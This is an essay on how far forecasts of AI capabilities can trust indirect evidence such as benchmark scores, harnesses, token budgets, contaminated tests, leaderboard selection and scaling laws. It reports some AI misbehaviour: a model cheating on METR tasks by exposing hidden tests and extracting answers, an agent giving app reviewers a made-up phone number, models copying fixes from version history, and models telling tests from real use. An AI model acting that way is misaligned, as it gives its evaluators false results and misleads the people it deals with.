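# The Reliability of Indirect Evidence in Forecasting AI Capabilities

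## What indirect evidence is and how a forecast is built from it

Forecasters of AI capabilities estimate what AI systems will be able to do at a future date. Governments, investors, research funders and AI companies use these forecasts to decide what to fund and how soon to prepare. Most forecasters work outside the companies that build the strongest systems. To predict what AI will do a year ahead, they can read test scores, estimates of computing power, surveys, trend charts and company announcements. They usually cannot run the newest models before release, and they cannot see developers' private measurements.

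In a typical case from 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos did not yet have a published time horizon. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimated the missing figure from a capability index, a single score per model that combines many tests. This index rises roughly in step with the time horizons measured by METR, a research organisation. He used that correlation to estimate a horizon of about 40 hours at a 50% success rate and about 6 hours at 80%. As he pointed out, the longest task in METR's set takes a person 30 hours, so the 40-hour estimate falls outside the range that METR's tasks cover.

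Todd was using indirect evidence, which is anything a forecaster uses in place of direct access. Direct access means being able to test the system or inspect its developer's internal data, including data on unreleased models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026, mentions some of what outsiders don't normally see: internal suites of AI research tasks, internal monitoring for signs that research is speeding up, and a survey of how staff use the models.

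The difference matters for estimating how much AI speeds up AI research. The Decoder reported Anthropic's statement that its developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents arrived. METR (2026) tried to convert an eightfold rise into a figure for researchers' productivity. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, a standard economic model of production gives a speed-up of $8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$. If AI speeds up low-stakes code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. Both estimates hold only if new code is worth as much as old code, and new code may just be wordier. METR noted that Anthropic's internal data could settle at least part of that doubt. Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

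Internal evidence can also be weak. METR (2026) concluded in May that the staff survey in Anthropic's February report provides little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and how it framed its questions.

### Why outsiders forecast, and by what methods

Outsiders forecast AI progress because decisions have to be made before the evidence is conclusive. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers: acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. They draw on forecasts and scenarios from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, and treat a plateau, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible between now and 2030. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario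 Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call for forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, because the firms that invest most in AI often make the boldest claims about its arrival.

A review for the research organisation RAND covers five kinds of evidence about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means, roughly, systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level.

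| Method | What goes in | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert surveys | Probabilities or dates from AI researchers | A 2023 survey put a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" at 2047; the 2022 survey had said 2060 | Answers shift with the wording, and nobody has a track record on AGI |
| Crowd forecasts and prediction markets | Many people's estimates, with rewards for accuracy | The Metaculus median moved from about 2070 (in 2020) to about 2033 (early 2026) | Questions need narrow criteria, which tend to set a lower bar |
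| Compute-based models | Computing power, its price, and an anchor such as the brain's computation | A 2020 model gave about 2050; newer data move it to around 2030 | Estimates of the anchor differ by orders of magnitude |
| Trend extrapolation | Past scores, computing power or time horizons | Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 | It cannot foresee breakthroughs or plateaus |
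| Investment signals | What large technology firms spend | More than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure | Firms may spend from fear of their rivals |

Some survey respondents may base their answers on what they have seen inside a laboratory, but readers of the survey see only their numbers. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment as highly robust signals and specific arrival dates as weak ones. They are rating how consistent and independent each signal is, so a highly rated signal can still be of little use for predicting a date. Their review also relies on indirect evidence. It uses only public sources, and language models drafted most of the prose, while the researchers checked the references.

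### The chain from a system to a forecast

A published score looks like a property of a model, much as height is a property of a person. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, treats it as an observation with several causes. In slightly simplified form:

$$Y = h_{b,v}(\theta;\ p, r, j) + \varepsilon$$

Here $Y$ is the score and $\theta$ is what the model can do. The function $h$ depends on the benchmark $b$ and its version $v$; $p$ is the way testers prompt and equip the model, $r$ the computing budget for the test, $j$ the judge or scoring procedure, and $\varepsilon$ the noise. Costa uses the equation to keep track of what, besides $\theta$, can change the score; he does not fit it to data. Five steps lead from $\theta$ to a forecast, and each can add an error.

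A test must first elicit the ability it is meant to measure. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, poses expert-level questions from many disciplines. The model takes the test inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and prompts and limits its attempts. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares several settings of a harness, ranging from one where the harness performs every critical step and the model fills in slots to one where the model does everything, including submitting the results. The first setting gives the highest average scores but hides differences between models that the second reveals.

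Test scores also depend on elicitation, the effort spent on getting a model to perform as well as it can. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far larger budgets of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) than testers usually allow, and let them submit answers repeatedly. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems. Raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam. The gain was only about 0.3 points on a medical benchmark and on one of the two software benchmarks.

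These figures need care because the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, the gains varied widely, and a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was right. In half the runs, the model was also told whether each answer was correct, information a real user often could not provide. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 without. Still, it is fairly clear that a tight budget makes a model look weaker than it is. The effect may be larger for newer models, since the two oldest models on FrontierMath stopped improving at smaller budgets than most of the later ones. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so tests may also miss a dangerous ability before release.

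The next step, scoring, can introduce errors. According to *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a length limit can cut off a valid response before it reaches its answer, and two programs that extract answers can give identical text different scores. Cutting off responses lowers scores, but the larger distortion often raises them. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that a task precise enough to benchmark is also precise enough to optimise for, and that test questions leak into training data. A high score may therefore overstate a model's broader ability. A benchmark can also fail to show progress once it is saturated, which *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) defines as the point where its scores no longer separate models of different ability.

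Companies then choose what to publish. This probably inflates the scores of models already on sale, since outside testers often get substantially lower results than developers report, according to research that Sarma and colleagues cite. Public scores understate the frontier, meaning the most capable systems at a given date whether or not they are public, because unannounced systems have no public scores. In April 2026 the frontier included Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute, where McFadyen and most of her co-authors work, direct access to a version of the model, while forecasters without such an arrangement had to rely on what others reported.

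The forecaster also needs to have read the public evidence. Evidence lag is the time between the date a piece of evidence refers to and the date someone uses it. By Sarma and colleagues' count, four leading companies released major models within 25 days in November and December 2025, so someone a month behind could have missed all of those releases. While capabilities are rising, a lag makes the estimate too low.

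The last step is extrapolation, which can overshoot or undershoot. Costa points out that a dated forecast also requires choosing what to predict, what to measure progress against, and what level counts as arrival. Progress can be measured against time or against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Training compute for frontier models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures progress over time. It merges many benchmarks into one scale, finds that the frontier gains 0.55 units a year, and extends that trend to about 4.4 units in October 2028. It also notes that the trend could change if computing power grows more slowly or if AI speeds up AI research. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) argues that a plateau is a highly plausible alternative to continued exponential growth.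 However, its plateau curves have more parameters than the exponential ones, and it tests the curves only on the data they were fitted to, so the good fit is weak evidence about the future.

### Three questions that forecasts often merge

The errors in this chain do not simply cancel, because they affect different judgments. Tight test budgets, unreleased models and reading results late mostly lead a forecaster to underrate what the best systems can do now. Training models towards the test leads her to overrate how well a score predicts performance outside it. She can be right about what AI can do now and still be wrong about how fast it is improving or what a score means for real work.

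The present level and the rate of improvement also require different evidence. Estimating the present level requires a well-funded test of the newest system. Estimating the rate requires the same test on many systems over time, and a flawed test may be good enough. If the test halves every model's measured time horizon, the doubling time (the time the horizon takes to double) is still correct. The estimate is wrong when the flaw changes from one generation to the next, as it would if fixed budgets understate newer models' horizons more than older ones'.

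Answering the third question requires watching the system work. Kapoor and colleagues asked an AI agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded after one avoidable human intervention. The run cost about $1,000, with $25 spent on development and nearly all the rest on repeatedly checking the review status. The agent also gave Apple's reviewers a made-up phone number. A benchmark of isolated coding skills would have missed both the agent's success with Apple's forms and the made-up number. However, a single run is weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed.

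Survey forecasts can differ by decades depending on which question is asked. The researchers whose median forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 2047 gave 2116 for the "full automation of labor". Some of that gap comes from wording, but the second forecast also depends on whether employers use the systems. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability exists somewhere, products and workplaces adopt it, and society measurably changes. They note that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right.

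### The right growth rate from the wrong start

Every forecast of growth starts from a baseline value, the present level as the forecaster believes it to be. Suppose, with invented figures, that on 1 January the best system has a time horizon of 8 hours at a 50% success rate, and that the horizon doubles every 4 months. After $t$ months it is

$$H(t) = 8 \times 2^{t/4}$$

which gives 64 hours after a year. A forecaster knows the doubling time exactly. Her baseline value, however, is 4 hours, from a table that was correct on 1 September and that she takes for current. She predicts $4 \times 2^{3} = 32$ hours, half the true figure. Her forecast will stay at half for as long as the trend holds, or, put differently, she will always be four months behind.

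A second forecaster starts from the correct 8 hours but wrongly believes that the doubling time is 5 months. He predicts $8 \times 2^{12/5}$, or about 42 hours, which is closer than her forecast. His error grows with time, while hers stays at a factor of two. At 20 months, both predict 128 hours and the correct value is 256. In this example, the error in the starting value matters more than the error in the growth rate before 20 months, and less after that.

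Forecasters normally give an interval as well as a single number. Her 90% interval might run from 22 to 46 hours, which doesn't include 64. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecaster's stated intervals, so about ninety of a hundred 90% intervals should contain the result. If she makes ten forecasts from the same old table, all ten will contain the same error, and her coverage could be zero even if she gets every growth rate right. To avoid this, her intervals would have to account for uncertainty about AI's current capabilities as well as their rate of improvement.

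## Published test scores as evidence of what a system can do

Forecasters often take their baseline from a published test score. A score of 60% is a reliable minimum for similar problems only if the model solved the test problems with the ability the test is meant to measure. A model that saw the answers in training, or found them during the test, may be less able than its score suggests. Treating the score as a maximum is just as risky, because the testers may have given the model too little memory or too small a budget, or the answer key may be wrong.

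### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for OpenAI's model from the same day in September 2026, 62.7% on one harness and 99.9% on another.

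The harnesses differ mainly in what information the model keeps. On the Standard harness, it carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and uses compaction, which summarises a long conversation so that the model can continue. The two headline scores come from different reasoning-effort settings, but that doesn't explain the gap. At the maximum setting, the model scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 98.6% on the Provider Adapter harness. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 35.2% and 96.7%. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at $18,817 against $26,098.

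OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how test settings can change a model's score, using the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI ran this comparison itself and benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra are consistent with its finding.

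The score a forecaster should use depends on the question. The 99.9% score is better evidence of what Astra can do with the memory features OpenAI built for it. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies because it gives every model the same minimal interface. However, OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning, so a harness that discards it may handicap them more than a model trained to write everything down.

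Two test scores measure progress only if they come from the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which TNW admits it also published. Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's from a different one. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, a rise of 55 points instead of 92. That is still a very large jump, but the other 37 points came from the change of harness.

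### Effort and budget

Coding tests show similar gaps. SWE-bench Verified has 500 repair tasks from open-source Python projects. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on it using a simple harness with three tools and a 50-message limit, and the model solved about 33% of the tasks. With the best public harness, the same model solved 62.2%.

Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores for January 2026 of 54% for models with little elicitation and 87% for the best available set-ups. A reader who saw only one of these numbers could be wrong by 33 points about what was being predicted. The higher forecast is closer to the public frontier, but the researchers point out that almost all its data points use different harnesses, so part of its upward trend may come from better harnesses rather than better models.

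Sometimes a developer publishes both a high and a low score for the same model. According to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, OpenAI announced o3-mini with one FrontierMath score of at most 10% and another of at least 25%. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, got 11% in its own test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says its results and OpenAI's may differ because OpenAI used a more powerful internal harness, more computing power during the test, or a different subset of problems. An outsider who doesn't know which reason applies can't tell whether any customer could have obtained the higher score.

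Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* also sets a budget for its standard test, with a hard limit of 1 million tokens per problem. The harness forces the model to submit an answer after 660,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues started from the same budget and got higher scores with a larger one, but their set-up was different, so it would be wrong to simply add their gain to Epoch's scores. It is more reasonable to conclude that Epoch's scores show what a model can do within a million tokens, and that some models could do more with a larger budget.

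### Answers the model already has

Developers train models on huge collections of public text and code, which may include the test itself, a problem researchers call contamination. SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed because its tasks are bugs that programmers have already fixed in public. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reports using GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the task description, for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identifier. GPT-5 could see the official fix while questioning the models, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in the strongest cases.

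GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which is better evidence of how much memory raised its score than its ability to recite some answers. In one of these tasks, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that the parameter had appeared in a particular release of the software. If memory explains all 31 successes, it added about 6 percentage points on the full set of 500 tasks, plus whatever it added on ordinary tasks. Some of the 31 may have been good guesses, however.

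A model can also look up the answer during the test. Hyrax (2026) describes a study by Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, of a newer coding test called SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 Max solved, it had retrieved the fix from the project's version history or the web. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Tasks solved with retrieval had contributed about 55 points to the original score, but the model lost only 14. If both figures cover the same tasks, it could solve roughly three quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix. Retrieval inflated the score, but by much less than the 63% suggests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions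 in this way.

### When cheating decides the result

Some models cheat on tests. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that contained the expected answer.

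METR estimates a time horizon by relating a model's successes to the length of the tasks, so it had to decide how to count these runs. The result depends almost entirely on that decision:

| How METR counts detected cheating | Time horizon at 50% success | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (runs discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
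| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given; beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

Counting a cheating run as a failure underrates a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success overrates a model that could not. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model, which is why the interval is so wide. The lowest and highest estimates are more than four doublings apart. At one doubling every seven months, the pace METR measured for 2019 to 2025, that would be over two and a half years of progress.

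METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, that Sol was not far beyond other leading models in software and research tasks. METR therefore had to rely partly on indirect evidence even though it had direct access to the model. It also believes that prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats, so another tester could find a different rate.

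### Audits of the tests themselves

Faulty tests can also lower a model's score by rejecting correct solutions. OpenAI audited the 138 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found that 59.4% of the 138 had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details, such as a particular function name, that the problem description may not mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

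The 59.4% covers only the problems OpenAI audited, which it picked because models tend to fail them. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full benchmark, so a model with no inside knowledge might get stuck near 84%. The best published score was 80.9% at the time of the audit, up from 74.9% six months earlier. Someone extrapolating these scores could have mistaken a slowdown caused by the test's faults for a slowdown in AI progress. To reach the 87% forecast by Pimpale and colleagues, a model would have had to pass some of the tasks that OpenAI considers defective.

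The audit covered problems that models fail, so it could hardly find tests that are too lenient, since models pass those. OpenAI's next audit covered such tests as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws the company's February 2026 recommendation of SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgment, classing 200 (27.4% of the public tasks) as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task independently of the agents, and their review classed 249 (34.1%) as broken.

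Strict tests and vague or misleading instructions make scores on this benchmark too low. Tests that cover too little of the requested feature make scores too high, because they let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named insufficient coverage as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so for only 4.1%.

By the engineers' figures, about 25% of the tasks had faults that mostly block correct solutions, so a model that passed tasks only by working out the solutions would score at most about 75%. Yet OpenAI reports that the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Either models passed some of the faulty tasks through memory, retrieval or lucky guesses, or the reviewers called some tasks broken that a good programmer can still solve. Probably both happened. Simply adding 25 or 30 points to a published score would be the wrong way to correct it.

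*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes one person's independent audit of the whole set, which found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. That is somewhat lower than OpenAI's estimate of about 30%, but the two are compatible because OpenAI also counts tasks that are too easy. OpenAI's reviewers looked closely only at tasks that the filter had flagged, so they may have missed faults in the other 445.

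FrontierMath had even more faults. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. When Epoch released the corrected version on 12 June, the figure was 42%. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a listing of Epoch's posts, the corrections raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar. One would expect this after fixing a wrong answer key, because the wrong key gives correct answers no credit and a model is unlikely to give the same wrong answer as the key. The old version was therefore still useful for ranking models, but a forecaster who took a baseline from it started too low.

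Epoch AI's newer set of unsolved problems avoids answer keys by asking for proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Errors can still arise when each problem is translated into Lean, and a correct proof of a mistranslated problem would earn credit for the wrong result. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* explains that AI translated 18 of the 68 problems and warns that errors may remain.

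### The best of many attempts

Even a sound test can mislead if developers publish only their best results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by having users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Some developers had tested many private variants there before a release. The researchers counted 27 variants tested by Meta between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 by Google in the same period, but found none from academic laboratories.

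Suppose a developer tests $N$ variants and publishes only the one with the highest measured rating. If $\hat\beta_k$ is the measured rating of variant $k$, then for two or more variants that compete on equal terms

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(\hat\beta_1,\dots,\hat\beta_N)] > \mathbb{E}[\hat\beta_k]$$

The best score among many variants is on average higher than the score of a single one, because the winning variant tends to be both better and luckier than the others. The part of its score that came from luck disappears when new votes come in, but the part that came from quality remains.

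How much this matters is disputed. Singh and colleagues report inconsistent results for their own simulation, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depends on a spread between variants that the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes accumulate.

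The researchers also ran a small experiment on the real site, submitting the same model twice under different names. The two copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena objects that the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlap. They do, but a developer who picks the highest score is exploiting this random variation. If the margin is a 95% interval, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points above the true rating. The margin shrinks with 3,000 votes per variant, which may explain much of the difference from LMArena's estimate.

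Luck therefore inflates a rating most at launch, when the press reports it. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants of a model in parallel, it would mark the model's rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. It also argues that helping developers find their best variant is good. That is good for a forecaster only if the public gets the same variant, and Singh and colleagues found no guarantee of this.

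LMArena also rejects the charge of secrecy. It says that its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may submit variants as far as capacity allows. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on it. The dispute matters for forecasting because Pimpale and colleagues used Arena ratings to predict coding scores, so any inflation that changes over time would carry over into their forecasts.

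### Tests near their maximum

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a benchmark can saturate even within a single model. On the Standard harness, its scores range from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning setting. On the Provider Adapter harness, they all lie between 96.7% and 99.9%, and Astra scores slightly lower at the maximum setting than at the high one. Scores this high leave too little room to measure any capability Astra still gains from extra reasoning.

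Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest set of problems, quickly reached the same point. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) put the leading score in June at 88%, for Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% in September. That is roughly all but one of the 43 problems, so a later model that was twice as good at mathematics could solve at most one more.

A saturated test shows that a system can do at least what the test requires, provided the system didn't already know the answers or cheat. It gives almost no evidence of how much more the system can do. On a chart, progress seems to stop because scores can't go any higher. A faulty test can produce the same flattening well below 100%, as SWE-bench Verified probably did. The last few points are also the least trustworthy, because the tasks that models still fail include a large share of the defective ones.

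### What to know about a score before using it

A score is usable once the reader knows which version of the model took the test, when, on what harness, with what budget, and who ran it. The version includes the reasoning setting, and for tests with public and private parts, the reader should also know which part the model faced. Four scores from ARC-AGI-3 show how much such a record adds:

| Score | Model and reasoning setting | Games | Harness | Cost of the run | Reported by |
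|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62.7% | GPT-6 Astra, maximum | Semi-private | Standard | $26,098 | ARC Prize, September 2026 |
| 99.9% | GPT-6 Astra, high | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | $18,817 | ARC Prize, September 2026 |
| 13.3% | GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | Public | Official | Not given | OpenAI, July 2026 |
| 38.3% | GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | Public | OpenAI's own, with reasoning kept | Not given | OpenAI, July 2026 |

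The first two rows share one set of games and the last two share another, so each pair shows roughly how the harness affected one model's score. No two rows cleanly measure progress from Sol to Astra. Measuring that requires Sol's score of 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

Whoever runs a test may also have ties to the developer. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its evaluation of Sol, though it says the review did not change its conclusions. Such ties are a reason to look for a second measurement, though they don't make a result wrong. A useful check is whether an outsider can reproduce the developer's number. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety reports that it reproduced OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.4 to validate its own set-up, and documents the hardware it used.

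Some of these facts are often missing. A forecaster can still use the score, but her interval for the model's present ability should then be wide enough to include a difference like the one between 33% and 62% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

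## Forecasts from computing power and scaling laws

Unlike a test score, which describes an existing model, computing power can support a forecast about a model that nobody has trained yet, because developers plan their largest training runs in advance and bigger runs have usually produced better models. Forecasters get from compute to a capability by using a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to compute, data or size. Most scaling laws predict loss, a measure of the model's prediction error. The forecaster then has to work out what that loss means for real tasks, which is much less reliable than forecasting the loss itself.

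### Compute and loss

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Its loss measures how badly it does so: the lower the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the higher the loss. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use the most common form of the law:

$$L(p,d) = \epsilon + \frac{\zeta}{p^{\iota}} + \frac{\eta}{d^{\kappa}}$$

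Here $L$ is the loss, $p$ the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and $d$ the number of training tokens. Researchers estimate the other five symbols from finished training runs. The most important is $\epsilon$, the irreducible loss, a floor that remains however large the model gets because nobody can predict text perfectly. Training compute is about $C = 6pd$. If the developer splits a budget between size and data in the best proportion, the loss above the floor shrinks as a power of compute:

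$$L - \epsilon \propto C^{-\frac{\iota\kappa}{\iota+\kappa}}$$

If $\iota$ and $\kappa$ were both 0.3 (invented figures), the combined exponent would be 0.15. Ten times the compute would then remove about 29% of the loss above the floor, and a hundred times the compute would remove about half.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known success of this method. OpenAI fitted $L(C) = aC^b + c$, where $c$ is the floor, to models trained in the same way as GPT-4 but with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any partial results, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data, and the prediction was highly accurate.

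Fitting such a curve takes care because small models are very sensitive to hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that developers choose before each run. Lourie and colleagues trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, they could not fit a usable law. With 64 combinations, the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it accurately predicted the performance of models with up to 268 million parameters.

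Extrapolating much further made small errors large. Curves fitted to separate samples of runs agreed near the data but diverged farther out, because a distant prediction depends mostly on the floor, and small models give little information about it. The researchers ran into this problem when they compared two versions of a network that place a normalisation step differently. The version that does worse at small sizes eventually overtakes the other if each has its own floor, but never does if they share one, so the same runs support opposite forecasts about very large models.

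Early scaling research also misled developers. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the two should grow at the same rate. According to Lourie and colleagues, the earlier conclusion led developers to train a generation of models on too little data. Anyone who forecast from those models would have underestimated how capable a model the same compute could produce once developers corrected the mistake.

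### From loss to success on tasks

Models trained on the same data to the same loss have roughly equal abilities, even when they differ in size or design. Lourie and colleagues took this finding from earlier research and confirmed it for their own small models on several tasks. This doesn't hold when the data change, as they often do between generations, so an outsider can't assume that a given loss will correspond to the same abilities in the next model as in the last.

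Even with fixed data, scores on many tasks don't follow a smooth curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores jumped suddenly, fell as models improved, went up and down, were too noisy, or showed no trend.

Whether a task's scores follow a regular trend depends on the experimental set-up, so the 39% is not a general success rate. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose steadily in one study but went up and down in another that used different models and fewer answer choices. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study only because the models' losses were too close together. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might therefore look regular in a better experiment, and some of the 18 regular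 ones might look irregular with a different set-up.

A weakness of multiple-choice tests is that a model's score depends on the probabilities it assigns to the wrong answers as well as the right one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces how this happens. A model assigns a probability to everything it could write next, including the answers on offer. The scoring program keeps only the probabilities of those answers, rescales them to add up to 1, and marks the question correct if the right answer has the highest probability.

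Suppose a question has four options and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.4. The model gets the question wrong if one wrong answer has 0.5, but right if the three wrong answers have 0.2 each. The loss on the right answer is the same in both cases ($-\ln 0.4 \approx 0.92$), so a forecaster who predicted that loss perfectly couldn't say whether the model would answer correctly. The forecaster could be sure it would only if the right answer had more than half of the rescaled probability, since no wrong answer could then beat it.

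Schaeffer and colleagues checked, question by question, how closely results tracked training compute in five model families. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. After the rescaling step, only 40% of the questions passed that threshold, and marking answers as simply right or wrong weakened the correlation further. Averaging over many questions doesn't reliably remove the problem, because shifts in probability among wrong answers may not cancel out. This explains part of why multiple-choice results are hard to predict, but it doesn't apply to tests in which the model writes a program or a full solution.

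### When task scores are predictable

The most optimistic recent result comes from Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped loss and predicted accuracy directly from compute:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

$Q$ is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero. The researchers fitted $A$ and $\alpha$ separately for each benchmark. They argue that predicting loss first, and then accuracy from loss, combines the errors of two fits. Using training runs of up to $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, they predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The error averaged 2 percentage points over twelve benchmarks and ranged from 0.5 on a science test to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

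*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports a similar backtest for tests in which the model has to produce an answer rather than choose one. It used models trained with less compute to predict the pass rate of the model trained with the most. The forecasts were useful when the largest model in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute, with relative errors levelling off at around 10%. When the fit included only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted curve became unreliable.

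Frontier training compute has grown four- to sixfold a year, so a factor of 6.7 is little more than a year of growth, and a factor of 100 is about three years. That would be a respectable forecasting range if developers kept the same methods throughout, but they change both the ratio of data to parameters and the mixture of training data. Krajewski and colleagues held that ratio fixed in their main law and used controlled data mixtures.

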